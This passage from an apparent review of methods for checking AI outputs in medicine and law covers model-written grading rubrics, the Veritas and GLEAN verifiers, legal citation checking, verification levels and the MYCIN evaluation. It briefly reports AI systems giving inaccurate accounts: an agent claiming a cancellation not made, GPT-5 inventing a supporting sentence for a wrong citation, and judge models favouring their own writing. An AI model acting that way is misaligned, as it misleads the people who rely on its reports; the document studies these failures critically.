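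The method relies on the eight answers differing where the model is unsure, so that a merged answer can keep the best part of each. This can be tested on math problems because they have known answers. On 500 competition problems, the merged answer differed from the most common answer 5% to 7% of the time, and when it did, it was right more than 80% of the time. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. On HealthBench, merged answers scored 3 or 4 points higher than single ones.

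Jayalath and colleagues then compared three sources of reward. They tested the trained models on 500 other conversations, using GPT-4o to score the answers against the physicians' rubrics.

| HealthBench score | Before training | Trained on a yes-or-no match with the merged answer | Trained on the model's own criteria | Trained on physicians' criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
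| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so training on the models' own criteria worked better than training on the physicians' for Gemma, equally well for Qwen and perhaps slightly worse for Llama. This is surprisingly good, because the physicians' criteria were the same kind of rubric that the test used. However, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the same judge marked both the training and test answers, which may inflate the gains.

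The yes-or-no match is a weak baseline. GPT-4o had to decide, as strictly as possible, whether an answer was equivalent to the merged one. Two long pieces of medical advice are seldom equivalent, so all eight answers probably often got the same reward, in which case the model learned nothing from them. The merged answer also contributed less than the method's name suggests. When Llama's criteria came from the question alone, the trained model still reached 0.34, more than half of the way from 0.29 to 0.38.

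In one of the paper's examples, a generated criterion has a serious flaw. A user asks for a hospital admission note for a 71-year-old man with a stroke and supplies the findings. The criterion requires the note to include "no chest pain, dyspnea, syncope, no diabetes/hypertension". The request mentions none of these, and it gives a blood pressure of 148/90, which is high. The model had presumably filled in the usual headings of such a note with invented findings, and a note that left them out would lose credit. GPT-4o could not catch the mistake, because its prompt contained the criterion and the answer but not the user's request.

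A mistake that all eight attempts share can enter the criteria in the same way. Training also makes the attempts more alike, until merging them adds almost nothing and the model stops improving, whether or not its answers are right.

### Rubrics for 823 clinical encounters

A model has more information for writing a check if it can read the record of the case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical program that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. They collected 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic.

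For each case, two clinicians, working separately, each compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. An automated judge then scored the best and worst notes three times each against that rubric. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and only 3,060 passed. Even experts who have just chosen between notes evidently find it hard to write criteria that reproduce their choice.

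OpenAI's o3 wrote the other set of rubrics, with four to six criteria for each case. It had the transcript, the patient's history and the existing chart note, but not the competing notes that the clinicians had compared. Its rubrics did not have to pass the test. They cost about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's.

Each of seven versions of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case, and every rubric ranked them. Shah and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means the rankings agree on 71% of pairs.

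| Median Kendall's tau | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First four versions | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three versions | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the first four versions, where the notes differed more in quality, a clinician's rubric clearly agreed better with another clinician's than with o3's. On the last three, it agreed with o3's at least as well. Shah and colleagues say this is partly because the notes had improved so much that their scores bunched near the maximum, which makes any two rankings agree less. They also say o3's rubrics had become better at ranking the notes, but that can't be right as stated, because o3 wrote one rubric per case and the study used it for all seven versions. About two thirds of o3's gain relative to clinicians came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The clinicians may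 have written their criteria around faults in the notes they compared, which later versions no longer had.

Two features of the design also increase agreement between any two rubrics. Every rubric had to include one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating the chart, and a clinician's rubric typically had only five criteria. The same automated judge applied all the rubrics.

Canvas Medical, which sells Hyperscribe, paid for the clinicians' work and employs several of the researchers. The study tests only whether a note records what happened in the consultation. The transcript contains most of what a good rubric for that task needs, but not the medical knowledge required to judge whether the doctor chose the right treatment. Shah and colleagues warn that agreement in ranking is not clinical equivalence.

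### What generated rubrics leave out

Writing criteria from the question alone is the hardest case for a model. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. In each set, 56% of the criteria had no close enough match in the other. The paper calls the model's unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a physician might approve of a criterion that the original writer didn't think of. The figure also depends on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the model's criteria were unmatched.

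An example in the paper is more worrying than these averages. A woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria for grading answers. All ten describe good behaviour, but only five award points for it, such as 5 points for recommending immediate transfer. The other five deduct points. For example, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications", which is the safe thing to do.

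The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. If it also told the woman to treat complications at home, it would no longer meet the −5 criterion and would score 5/17, or 0.29. Reversed points like these may explain why, in the paper, answers written by physicians averaged −0.035 on the generated rubrics and 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics.

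Dhole and Agichtein improved the rubrics by showing the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions before it wrote its own. The share of physicians' criteria without a match fell from 56% to 41%, and the average score of the physicians' answers rose to 0.408. The correlation between scores from generated and physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, which is still moderate. But the new rubrics were more repetitive. In the labour example, one criterion rewards advice to transfer the woman and another penalises failing to stress it, so the same point counts twice. The method also still requires expert rubrics for related questions.

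A 14-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, so better models may make fewer of these mistakes. But *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that even state-of-the-art models lag considerably behind human rubric writers. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, selected to include cases where superficial qualities can mislead a judge. Experts wrote criteria for each pair from the instructions alone. The pairs come from general collections of human preferences (*Rubricon*, 2026), so the benchmark does not specifically test medical or legal expertise.

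These shortfalls don't contradict the good results in *Compute as Teacher*. Training needs rewards that favour better answers on average over thousands of conversations. A generic criterion such as "recommends consulting a healthcare provider" can do that and still be useless for judging whether one answer about obstructed labour is safe. Expert rubrics likewise ranked whole systems more reliably than they marked single answers.

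Many bad rubrics would fail a simple test of whether they score the better of two answers higher. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model writes criteria by contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one, and a filter then removes rubrics that don't reproduce the preference. Shah and colleagues applied a similar test to clinicians. A rubric with reversed points would often fail it. Somebody must already know which answer is better in at least one pair, but choosing between two answers takes less work than writing a full rubric. Shah and colleagues already had such pairs for every case and could have tested o3's rubrics on them.

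### One model as author and judge

If one model both writes the criteria and applies them, the same gap in its knowledge can affect both steps. A model that doesn't know that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy will leave the danger out of the rubric and won't notice the omission when it marks the answers. A model may also interpret a vague criterion, such as "explains the risks clearly", in a way that favours answers like its own. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's verdict inherits the model's biases, and cites research which found that models recognise and favour their own writing.

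The experiments above don't measure how large this bias is. A side experiment in *Compute as Teacher* comes closest. In it, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and the criteria, and also marked the answers during training. It reached 0.48 on HealthBench, compared with 0.54 when the larger Llama 3.3 70B did the marking. But a small judge makes more mistakes of every kind, and the larger judge closely resembled the Llama model that marked the final test. Either of these could account for the 0.06 gap.

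Shah and colleagues had the data for a better test of whether o3 favors OpenAI's notes. o3, which wrote the rubrics, is an OpenAI model, and half of the notes came from OpenAI's models and half from Anthropic's. Clinicians who didn't know the source preferred Anthropic's: 72% of the "best" or "worst" labels they gave Anthropic's notes were "best", compared with 57% for OpenAI's. If o3's rubrics had ranked OpenAI's notes higher than the clinicians' rubrics did, that would have been direct evidence of bias, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

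Developers can reduce the problem by giving the judge information that the answering model lacked. According to press reports in 2025, OpenAI does something like this with a "universal verifier", a model that researches another model's answers in various sources and then grades them. The reports linked the verifier to OpenAI's gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI announced the score, but the link to the verifier rests on the press reports, which leave the technical details unclear and give no error rate that an outsider could check. Even if the reports are accurate, success on olympiad problems is weak evidence that the method works in law or medicine, because an olympiad proof is valid or invalid whatever the judge decides, even when it is written in ordinary language that a simple program can't check.

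### Veritas and the evidence a verifier can see

A model can also write the check as a program, which applies the same test to every attempt without a judge model. Veritas is a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, files and tools, and it has a coding agent write these programs. A coding agent is an AI system that can read files, run commands and write code. The agent receives a task and the environment in which other agents will later attempt it, then writes a generated verifier that will pass or fail their attempts. It sees no correct solution or attempts, since none exist yet. If the verifier crashes or passes something known to be wrong, such as an untouched environment, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

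Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it runs. In τ²-bench, one of the benchmarks, which simulates customer service at an airline and a bank, the verifier receives the conversation and the company's database before and after it. If the database can show whether the agent met a requirement, the instructions tell the verifier to go by the database, even if the conversation contradicts it, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking that is still in the database.

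In one bank task, a customer asks about a fee rebate, and the agent has to verify her identity and record that it did. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took a successful run and removed only the step that recorded the verification, so the customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, had written a verifier that accepted either a database record or a conversation like this one, and that verifier passed the run. The verifier from Veritas required the record and failed the run.

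When no evidence on the list can show whether an agent met a requirement, Veritas tells the coding agent to leave the requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute. Suppose a medical assistant must make sure a patient understands when to come back to hospital. The transcript doesn't show whether the patient understood. A verifier that searched for the words "I understand" would pass the assistant if a confused patient said them, and fail it if a patient who did understand just said "thanks". If the requirement is left unchecked, people at least know that they still have to check it themselves.

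Veritas doesn't enforce this instruction. In an earlier version, the coding agent had to declare which evidence each check used and which requirements no evidence could show. The researchers dropped this enforcement because it didn't improve agreement enough to meet their own standard. The finished verifier returns only a pass, a fail or no verdict, so a user can't tell from a pass which requirements went unchecked.

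The second addition is a library of 19,603 rules about what tasks require but don't state. In one airline task, a customer with silver membership asks for her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket. The airline's policy allows one bag, but Claude Code, the coding agent that writes the verifier, can't see the policy. Without the library, it looked through existing basic-economy bookings, found none with a bag and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its verifier rejected a correct booking. With Veritas's additions, it found a rule from another task that gave silver members two bags in ordinary economy. It guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer, which happened to be right.

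The third addition is a set of nine principles for writing the verifier. They include checking results rather than the method, failing an attempt that only claims success, and using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. One science task required a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment already contained a placeholder that always answered with the centre of the plate. OpenCode's verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The verifier from Veritas altered the signals to include artificial damage at three chosen points and required the program to find each one within 3 cm. These points served as known answers for a task that had come without any, and the placeholder failed.

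### How well the generated verifiers performed

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested Veritas on four benchmarks that already have official verifiers. They removed tasks and attempts where they found the official verdict wrong, then measured Cohen's kappa between the generated and official verdicts. A missing verdict counted as an error. Veritas and seven ordinary coding agents used the same model, GLM-5.2.

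| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Best ordinary agent | Veritas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | Airline and bank customer service | 58 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 138 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 33 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its leads were small. On τ²-bench it beat Claude Code by 0.061, while two runs of Claude Code in the same configuration differed by 0.083. The researchers also used the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table to design Veritas. They added the other two benchmarks after finishing the design, so those results are a fairer test, though they come from only 33 and 39 tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GLM-5.2, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks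 with reported results.

The differences between the ordinary agents are much larger than Veritas's lead. On τ²-bench their kappas ranged from 0.164 to 0.726, although they all used the same model. Some of the low scores on other benchmarks came from agents that failed to produce a working verifier. On Terminal-Bench, an agent called pi agreed best with the official verdicts on the attempts it judged (0.671), but it gave no verdict on 67 of 189 attempts, which reduced its score to 0.048.

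Zhang, Bai and colleagues also removed each of the three additions in turn. On τ²-bench, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.726 without the evidence list, to 0.472 without the rule library and to 0.250 without the writing principles. The last figure is lower than the 0.563 that OpenCode, the agent Veritas is built on, scored with no additions. Given more rules but no advice on how to use them, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

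Rejecting correct work remained the main weakness even with all three additions. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the official reference solutions. They rejected 89% of the wrong attempts that the researchers made by cutting short or corrupting a reference solution. For these two groups, the false-rejection rate is 55% and the false-pass rate is 11%, so J is 0.34. The ordinary agents accepted even fewer reference solutions, between 30% and 42%. If a hospital used such a verifier to decide which outputs a doctor should review, the doctor would spend a lot of time reviewing correct outputs, but the verifier would let through fairly few of the bad outputs it was built to catch.

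Looser checks can reduce false rejections, but they can also let wrong answers pass, which the benchmarks may not reveal. One Terminal-Bench task asks for certain positions in six protein sequences. A coding agent from the developer of the Qwen models wrote a verifier that used its own rule to guess the answer and rejected the only correct solution. With the same Qwen model, Veritas wrote a verifier that checked only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid, so the correct solution passed. A correctly formatted wrong answer that picked other amino acids of the same kind would also have passed. The test attempts included no such answer, because every wrong one had a missing or damaged answer file. The paper acknowledges that attempts by real agents may be harder to judge than constructed ones.

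The results provide no evidence about legal work. About 8,800 entries in the rule library come from PRBench's legal rubrics, but none of the benchmarks contains a legal task. Veritas consults the library only when the verifier can see what an agent said or did, which is the case for only one of the four benchmarks in the table, τ²-bench. The relevant rules for that benchmark are 775 airline and banking entries taken from τ²-bench itself. The fall to 0.472 without the library therefore shows the value of rules written for the same airline and bank.

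Legal rules are harder to reuse, because a PRBench criterion that is right for one contract may be wrong for a similar one under another state's law. The guess about the baggage allowance was harmless because the airline's policy happened to follow the expected pattern. A verifier that guessed in the same way about the sales manager's clause could apply a neighbouring state's rule, and there would be no official verdict to check it against.

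## Tying the check to guidelines, statutes and sources

In the airline task, Claude Code had to guess the baggage allowance because it couldn't see the airline's policy. In medicine and law, much of the policy is public, in clinical guidelines, statutes and court decisions. A verifier can look up the rule and compare an output with it. The rule then serves as an anchor, which is a source outside the judge that a verdict rests on. A later outcome can also be an anchor. Anyone who doubts the verdict can consult the same source and argue about it. But the verifier still has to read the anchor correctly, and the anchor has to be right about the case.

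### Checking a diagnosis against guidelines

GLEAN is a verifier for AI agents that diagnose patients. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tested it on agents that read a patient's history, request examinations and laboratory results one after another, and then name a disease. GLEAN checks each diagnosis in four stages:

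1. A program finds up to three clinical guidelines that match the agent's final diagnosis.
2. For each step the agent took, a judge model reads a guideline and the record up to that point, and answers whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The step's score, s, is the probability that the model gives to "yes", divided by the total it gives to "yes" and "no".
3. The program converts each score into log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), and adds them up. The last step counts in full, the one before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on.
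4. A logistic regression turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. The researchers fitted it to 100 agent runs whose diagnoses they knew to be right or wrong.

Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their log-odds are 2.20, 0 and 1.39. GLEAN weights these by 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the total is 0.25 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1.39 = 1.94. Early steps get less weight because the agent had seen little of the evidence when it took them. With several guidelines, GLEAN keeps two totals, one using each step's average score across the guidelines and the other using its lowest.

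GLEAN does more checking when the result is uncertain, which it defines as an entropy above 0.5, or a probability between about 20% and 80% if the entropy uses natural logarithms. It adds one more guideline for the same diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses. Fever and abdominal pain, for example, fit many diseases, so a step that also agrees with the guideline for a competing diagnosis is weaker evidence. GLEAN subtracts a fifth of the competing diagnosis's log-odds from the step's own, so a step that scores 0.9 on both drops to about 0.85.

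The test cases came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The patients had diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis, which are inflammations of the colon, gallbladder and pancreas. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B, acted as agents, and each also judged its own steps. For each model, the researchers selected 2,000 runs, half of which ended in the correct diagnosis.

The table gives results for the smaller model on all three diseases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a diagnosis is correct and the truth, which is counted as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and a verifier that always answered 50% would get 0.25.

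| Verifier | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model whether the diagnosis is correct | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Agreement among 16 attempts | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 0.93 | 0.10 |

With one guideline, GLEAN did slightly better than the agreement method while using about a sixth as much text. Its performance depended heavily on the guideline's content. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.63 when an empty placeholder replaced the guideline, and to 0.76 when a short abstract did. GLEAN can also choose between attempts. The smaller agent diagnosed 52% of cases correctly on a single attempt, and 77% when GLEAN with three guidelines picked the best of 16. Choosing by agreement among the attempts gave 69%.

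The test was easier than hospital practice in two ways. First, every patient had one of three diseases, so any other diagnosis was wrong. A program that accepted those three diagnoses and rejected all others might have scored well without reading any guideline, and the paper doesn't compare GLEAN with such a program. Second, the competing diagnoses appear to have come from those the agent gave patients with the same disease. A hospital couldn't select them this way, because it doesn't yet know which disease the patient has. Reading one more guideline, which avoids this problem, gave a little over half of the improvement when tested alone.

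GLEAN also needs ground truth for its probabilities. It uses 100 labelled runs, which is few compared with what a trained reward model usually needs, but somebody must know the correct diagnosis for each. The same runs may not work for a different agent. When Qwen3-30B checked the smaller model's diagnoses, it ranked them well, but its stated probabilities differed from the actual success rate by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 when the smaller model checked its own.

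Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs with GLEAN's scores on screen and rated its overall usefulness 4.67 out of 5. No group reviewed the runs without the scores, so the review doesn't show whether the scores help doctors find more errors.

### From finding a case to applying it

Lawyers check a citation by asking a series of narrower questions. A program can partly answer most of them by searching a database or a page for a match.

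| Question | What lookup can settle | What still takes judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the cited case exist? | Whether a database has a case with that name and reference | Whether a missing case is an invention or a gap in the database |
| Is it still good law? | Whether a database lists a later decision that overrules it | Whether the later decision affects the point at issue |
| Does the passage support the proposition? | Whether the quoted words are on the cited page | Whether the passage means what the lawyer claims |
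| Does it apply to these facts? | Very little | Whether the differences between the two cases matter |

Language models have made it urgent to check that cited cases exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also inserted errors into excerpts from American appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them using CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, while GPT-5 searched elsewhere and flagged only 25%. In Canada, a failed search is better evidence that a case doesn't exist, because a single free database has nearly all decisions since 2001.

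CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Commercial databases track later decisions, but a warning there doesn't establish that the cited point was overruled, since a court may overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact. Neither Liu and colleagues' error categories nor the next experiment covers overruled cases.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if a cited page supports a claim. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them. The corruption easiest to detect replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, while the hardest kept the case and changed only the page number. The model judged each citation from the paragraph that contained it and the text of the cited page.

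All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning passed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 13% of the valid citations. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the pages counted as wrong may have supported the claim.

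One citation was for the rule that courts must read a company's statements in context, but the altered reference led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the reference and, in its explanation, invented a sentence about context and attributed it to the page. A lawyer who read only that explanation would have had no reason to check further. About two thirds of GPT-5's explanations for missed errors described explicit support that wasn't there.

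Catching many of these mistakes didn't require legal judgement. When GPT-5 missed the error in a paragraph that quoted the case, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have found most of these errors if it allowed for the brackets and omissions that lawyers put in quotations. A developer should run every possible lookup before using a model to judge.

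Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the model to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because its topic matched. The models caught more errors but rejected more valid citations, and Verma concludes that they became more sceptical without becoming more selective. That is a little harsh, since J, the measure that subtracts both error rates from 1, rose for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions. But when most citations are sound, the stricter prompt can add many more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a document has 100 citations, 5 of them to the wrong page. At the measured rates, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch 3.0 of the 5 on average and wrongly flag 12 of the other 95. With the stricter prompt, it would catch 3.7 and wrongly flag between 18 and 19.

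In Liu and colleagues' test, the agents had to find the text themselves. Wrong page numbers were again the hardest errors to catch. GPT-5 found only 53% of them, compared with 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings. This was partly because a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. But Verma's models were given the right page and still missed many errors, so better access to court decisions would solve only part of the problem.

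A report can look much better supported without its citations becoming more accurate. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores Chinese legal research reports on 72 topics. It scores each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim beside it. It then multiplies the three scores, so a fabricated source earns nothing, however well its supposed content fits the argument. A weighted sum would give it partial credit. A Qwen model made 4 case citations without search tools and 146 when it could search for both cases and statutes. Its score for the amount of legal evidence rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but its average citation score fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74.

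The hardest question to check is whether a case applies to new facts. A court can accept that an earlier decision is valid and still "distinguish" it, or explain why it doesn't govern the present case. For the sales manager's clause, no database entry can settle whether an earlier ruling about a salesman who took a client list governs a manager who took nothing. Verma's small exploratory tests with cases that other courts had distinguished or criticised suggest that these may be even harder for models than wrong pages.

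### The six verification autonomy levels

A word like "verified" could describe any of these checks. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale of verification autonomy levels, which grade a verifier by where its ground truth comes from and what its verdict guarantees.

| Level | Source of the check | What a pass guarantees | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | The model's own claim | Nothing | A model reports that it checked its work |
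| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the task | The output matches the rules | A form has every required field |
| L2 | An independent record of the truth | The answers offered are correct | Putting a proposed solution back into an equation |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | No answer is missing, for that property | Solving the equation and comparing all solutions |
| L4 | A formal proof system | Nothing is missing, across a whole domain | A compiler that proves programs free of certain memory errors |
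| L5 | A check for every possible property | Impossible without restrictions | None |

The step from L2 to L3 is the step from correctness to completeness. In one of Yin's experiments, a mathematical problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. A program substituted 2 into the problem and accepted the answer, because substitution couldn't reveal the missing 0. Similarly, a verifier may confirm every citation in a legal brief without noticing that the lawyer left out the one contrary decision.

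Yin argues that diagnosis and legal analysis stop at L2 because their answers depend on an open-ended world that no program can list in full. A program can go further only on a part that someone has turned into exact rules. Yin's example is suspected appendicitis. In a set of fictional cases, a model made three confident diagnoses on too little evidence, and a simple rule about missing laboratory results caught all three. Yin then replaced that rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight signs and test results. A program extracts these from the patient's record and adds up their points. If any are missing, it gives the range of possible scores.

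For one patient, the possible scores ranged from 3 to 8, too wide to support a firm diagnosis, so the program flagged the model's confident answer. For another, they ranged from 7 to 9. The lowest possible score already reached the high-risk threshold, so the program didn't flag the answer, although a blood count was missing. Yin classes this check as L3 within appendicitis, but by the paper's definition the L3 guarantee covers only records with all eight items, and neither patient's record was complete.

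The scale is useful mainly as a set of questions for a developer who claims to have verified something. It needs more testing before it can be used as a standard. Language models that applied it independently to about 50 verification schemes agreed fairly well with each other (kappas of 0.77 to 0.84) but less well with Yin's own classifications (0.43 to 0.55). No independent human raters have tried it yet.

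A higher level also doesn't always reveal more about the patient. Examining an appendix in a laboratory after a surgeon removes it is an L2 check, and it shows whether the diagnosis was right. A perfect calculation of the Alvarado score would be L3, but it shows only that the patient meets the rule, and some patients who meet it don't have appendicitis. Yin acknowledges that a level doesn't guarantee that the check tests the right property.

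### Why conformity is not correctness

An output conforms to an authority if it meets the authority's requirements, and it is correct if it gives the right answer to the patient's or client's question. Verifiers with anchors mostly measure conformity, which is useful because a good guideline condenses more evidence than any one doctor could review, and GLEAN did far better with guidelines than without them. But a high rate of conformity is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the authority is right about the cases being checked.

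The connection is closer in law than in medicine. A valid statute that voids all non-compete clauses makes the sales manager's clause unenforceable. A medical guideline can recommend a drug but can't make it work.

Conflicting guidelines are the simplest case in which conforming to a guideline doesn't show that advice is correct. Suppose that one medical body recommends a mammogram every year for a woman of 50 and another recommends one every two years, as American bodies have done. Advice to come back in a year conforms to one guideline and violates the other. If GLEAN's method scored that advice 0.9 against the first guideline and 0.1 against the second, the average would be 0.5 and the lowest score 0.1. Advice to come back in two years would have the same average and lowest score, with the two scores reversed. Adding more guidelines would only show how many bodies prefer each interval.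 The bodies may also disagree because they weigh benefits and harms differently, since more frequent screening finds some cancers earlier but causes more false alarms. The most a verifier can usefully do here is report which guideline the advice follows and leave the choice to the woman and her doctor.

Another problem arises when a patient differs from the patients the guideline was based on. Here there is a correct answer, but following the guideline can lead to the wrong one. Fever and signs of infection in the blood account for 4 of the 10 points in the Alvarado score, and a patient with a suppressed immune system can have appendicitis without any of these signs. Even with every other sign, that patient would score 6, below the high-risk threshold of 7. A verifier that required a high-risk score would reject the correct diagnosis even if it calculated the score correctly.

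Fitting the verifier to past outcomes, as GLEAN does, helps only if the past cases include enough patients with suppressed immunity. If one patient in 50 has the condition, 100 labelled cases will contain about two, too few to have much effect on the stated probabilities. An expert who already knows about this exception can instead write it into the check, so that the verifier returns no verdict for these patients. Later outcomes can reveal exceptions that nobody expected, if the hospital follows up the patients whose diagnoses the verifier rejected.

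Legal advice can pass every check and still turn out wrong if a court soon overrules the precedent it relies on. Suppose a state's courts have enforced one-year non-compete clauses for decades under a single leading decision, and the state's highest court has just agreed to reconsider it. The employer's lawyer advises that the sales manager's clause is enforceable and cites the decision. The case exists, it is still good law, the cited passage supports the claim, and the facts match. Two months later the court overrules the decision. Courts often apply a new rule to contracts signed under the old one, so an employer who followed the advice may lose.

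Whether the advice was wrong depends on the question. It correctly stated the law on that day, and a verdict that included the date would remain true. But the employer presumably wanted to know whether a court would enforce the clause once the manager left, which requires predicting a future ruling. A verifier could improve that prediction by reporting the pending case and any recent criticism of the precedent. Developers could test such warnings on precedents that courts have overruled.

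Checking for conformity can also reject an argument that turns out to be right. The manager's lawyer might file a brief arguing that the old decision was a mistake. A verifier that tested each conclusion against existing precedent would fail that brief until the court agreed with it.

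## When agreement between judges is evidence

Guidelines and precedents can't settle every case, so developers also ask several judges and check whether they agree. Researchers at Stanford used this approach in the 1970s to evaluate MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. Specialists often disagreed about which drugs a patient should get, so there was no answer key. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had specialists rate both the program's advice and physicians' advice.

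### Eight specialists rate MYCIN

A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment based on the same written summaries. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

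Eight specialists from other institutions then each wrote a prescription for every case and rated the ten others as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that a computer had written some of them. Critics of an earlier evaluation had objected to evaluators from MYCIN's own university, partly because prescribing habits differ between regions.

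| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight specialists (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

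MYCIN got the highest rating, but it led the best faculty specialist by only 2 ratings out of 80. The study's 800 ratings covered only ten patients, so one unusual case could change eight of a prescriber's ratings at once. The results support the claim that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists, but they give little support to the claim that it was better than the best of them.

The last column is based on the organism that doctors eventually identified as the cause of each infection. It doesn't match the ratings closely. The highest-rated faculty specialist missed one treatable pathogen, and the lowest-rated missed none. A prescription can cover the organism responsible and still be poor practice. The hospital's own physicians never missed a treatable pathogen, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. The specialists'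 opinions therefore added information that the laboratory results lacked. Eight opinions add less to one when the specialists often make the same mistakes.

### Three judges who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. All three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of questions, so a unanimous verdict is right 51.2/52.0 = 98.5% of the time.

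If three judges are each right 80% of the time and all make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add no information.

Real panels fall in between. Suppose 10% of the questions contain a trap that fools all three judges, and on the rest each judge is right eight times out of nine, independently of the others. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

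| Errors | Unanimous verdicts | Majority right | Right when unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 52% | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Shared on 10% of questions | 73% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| All shared | 100% | 80% | 80% |

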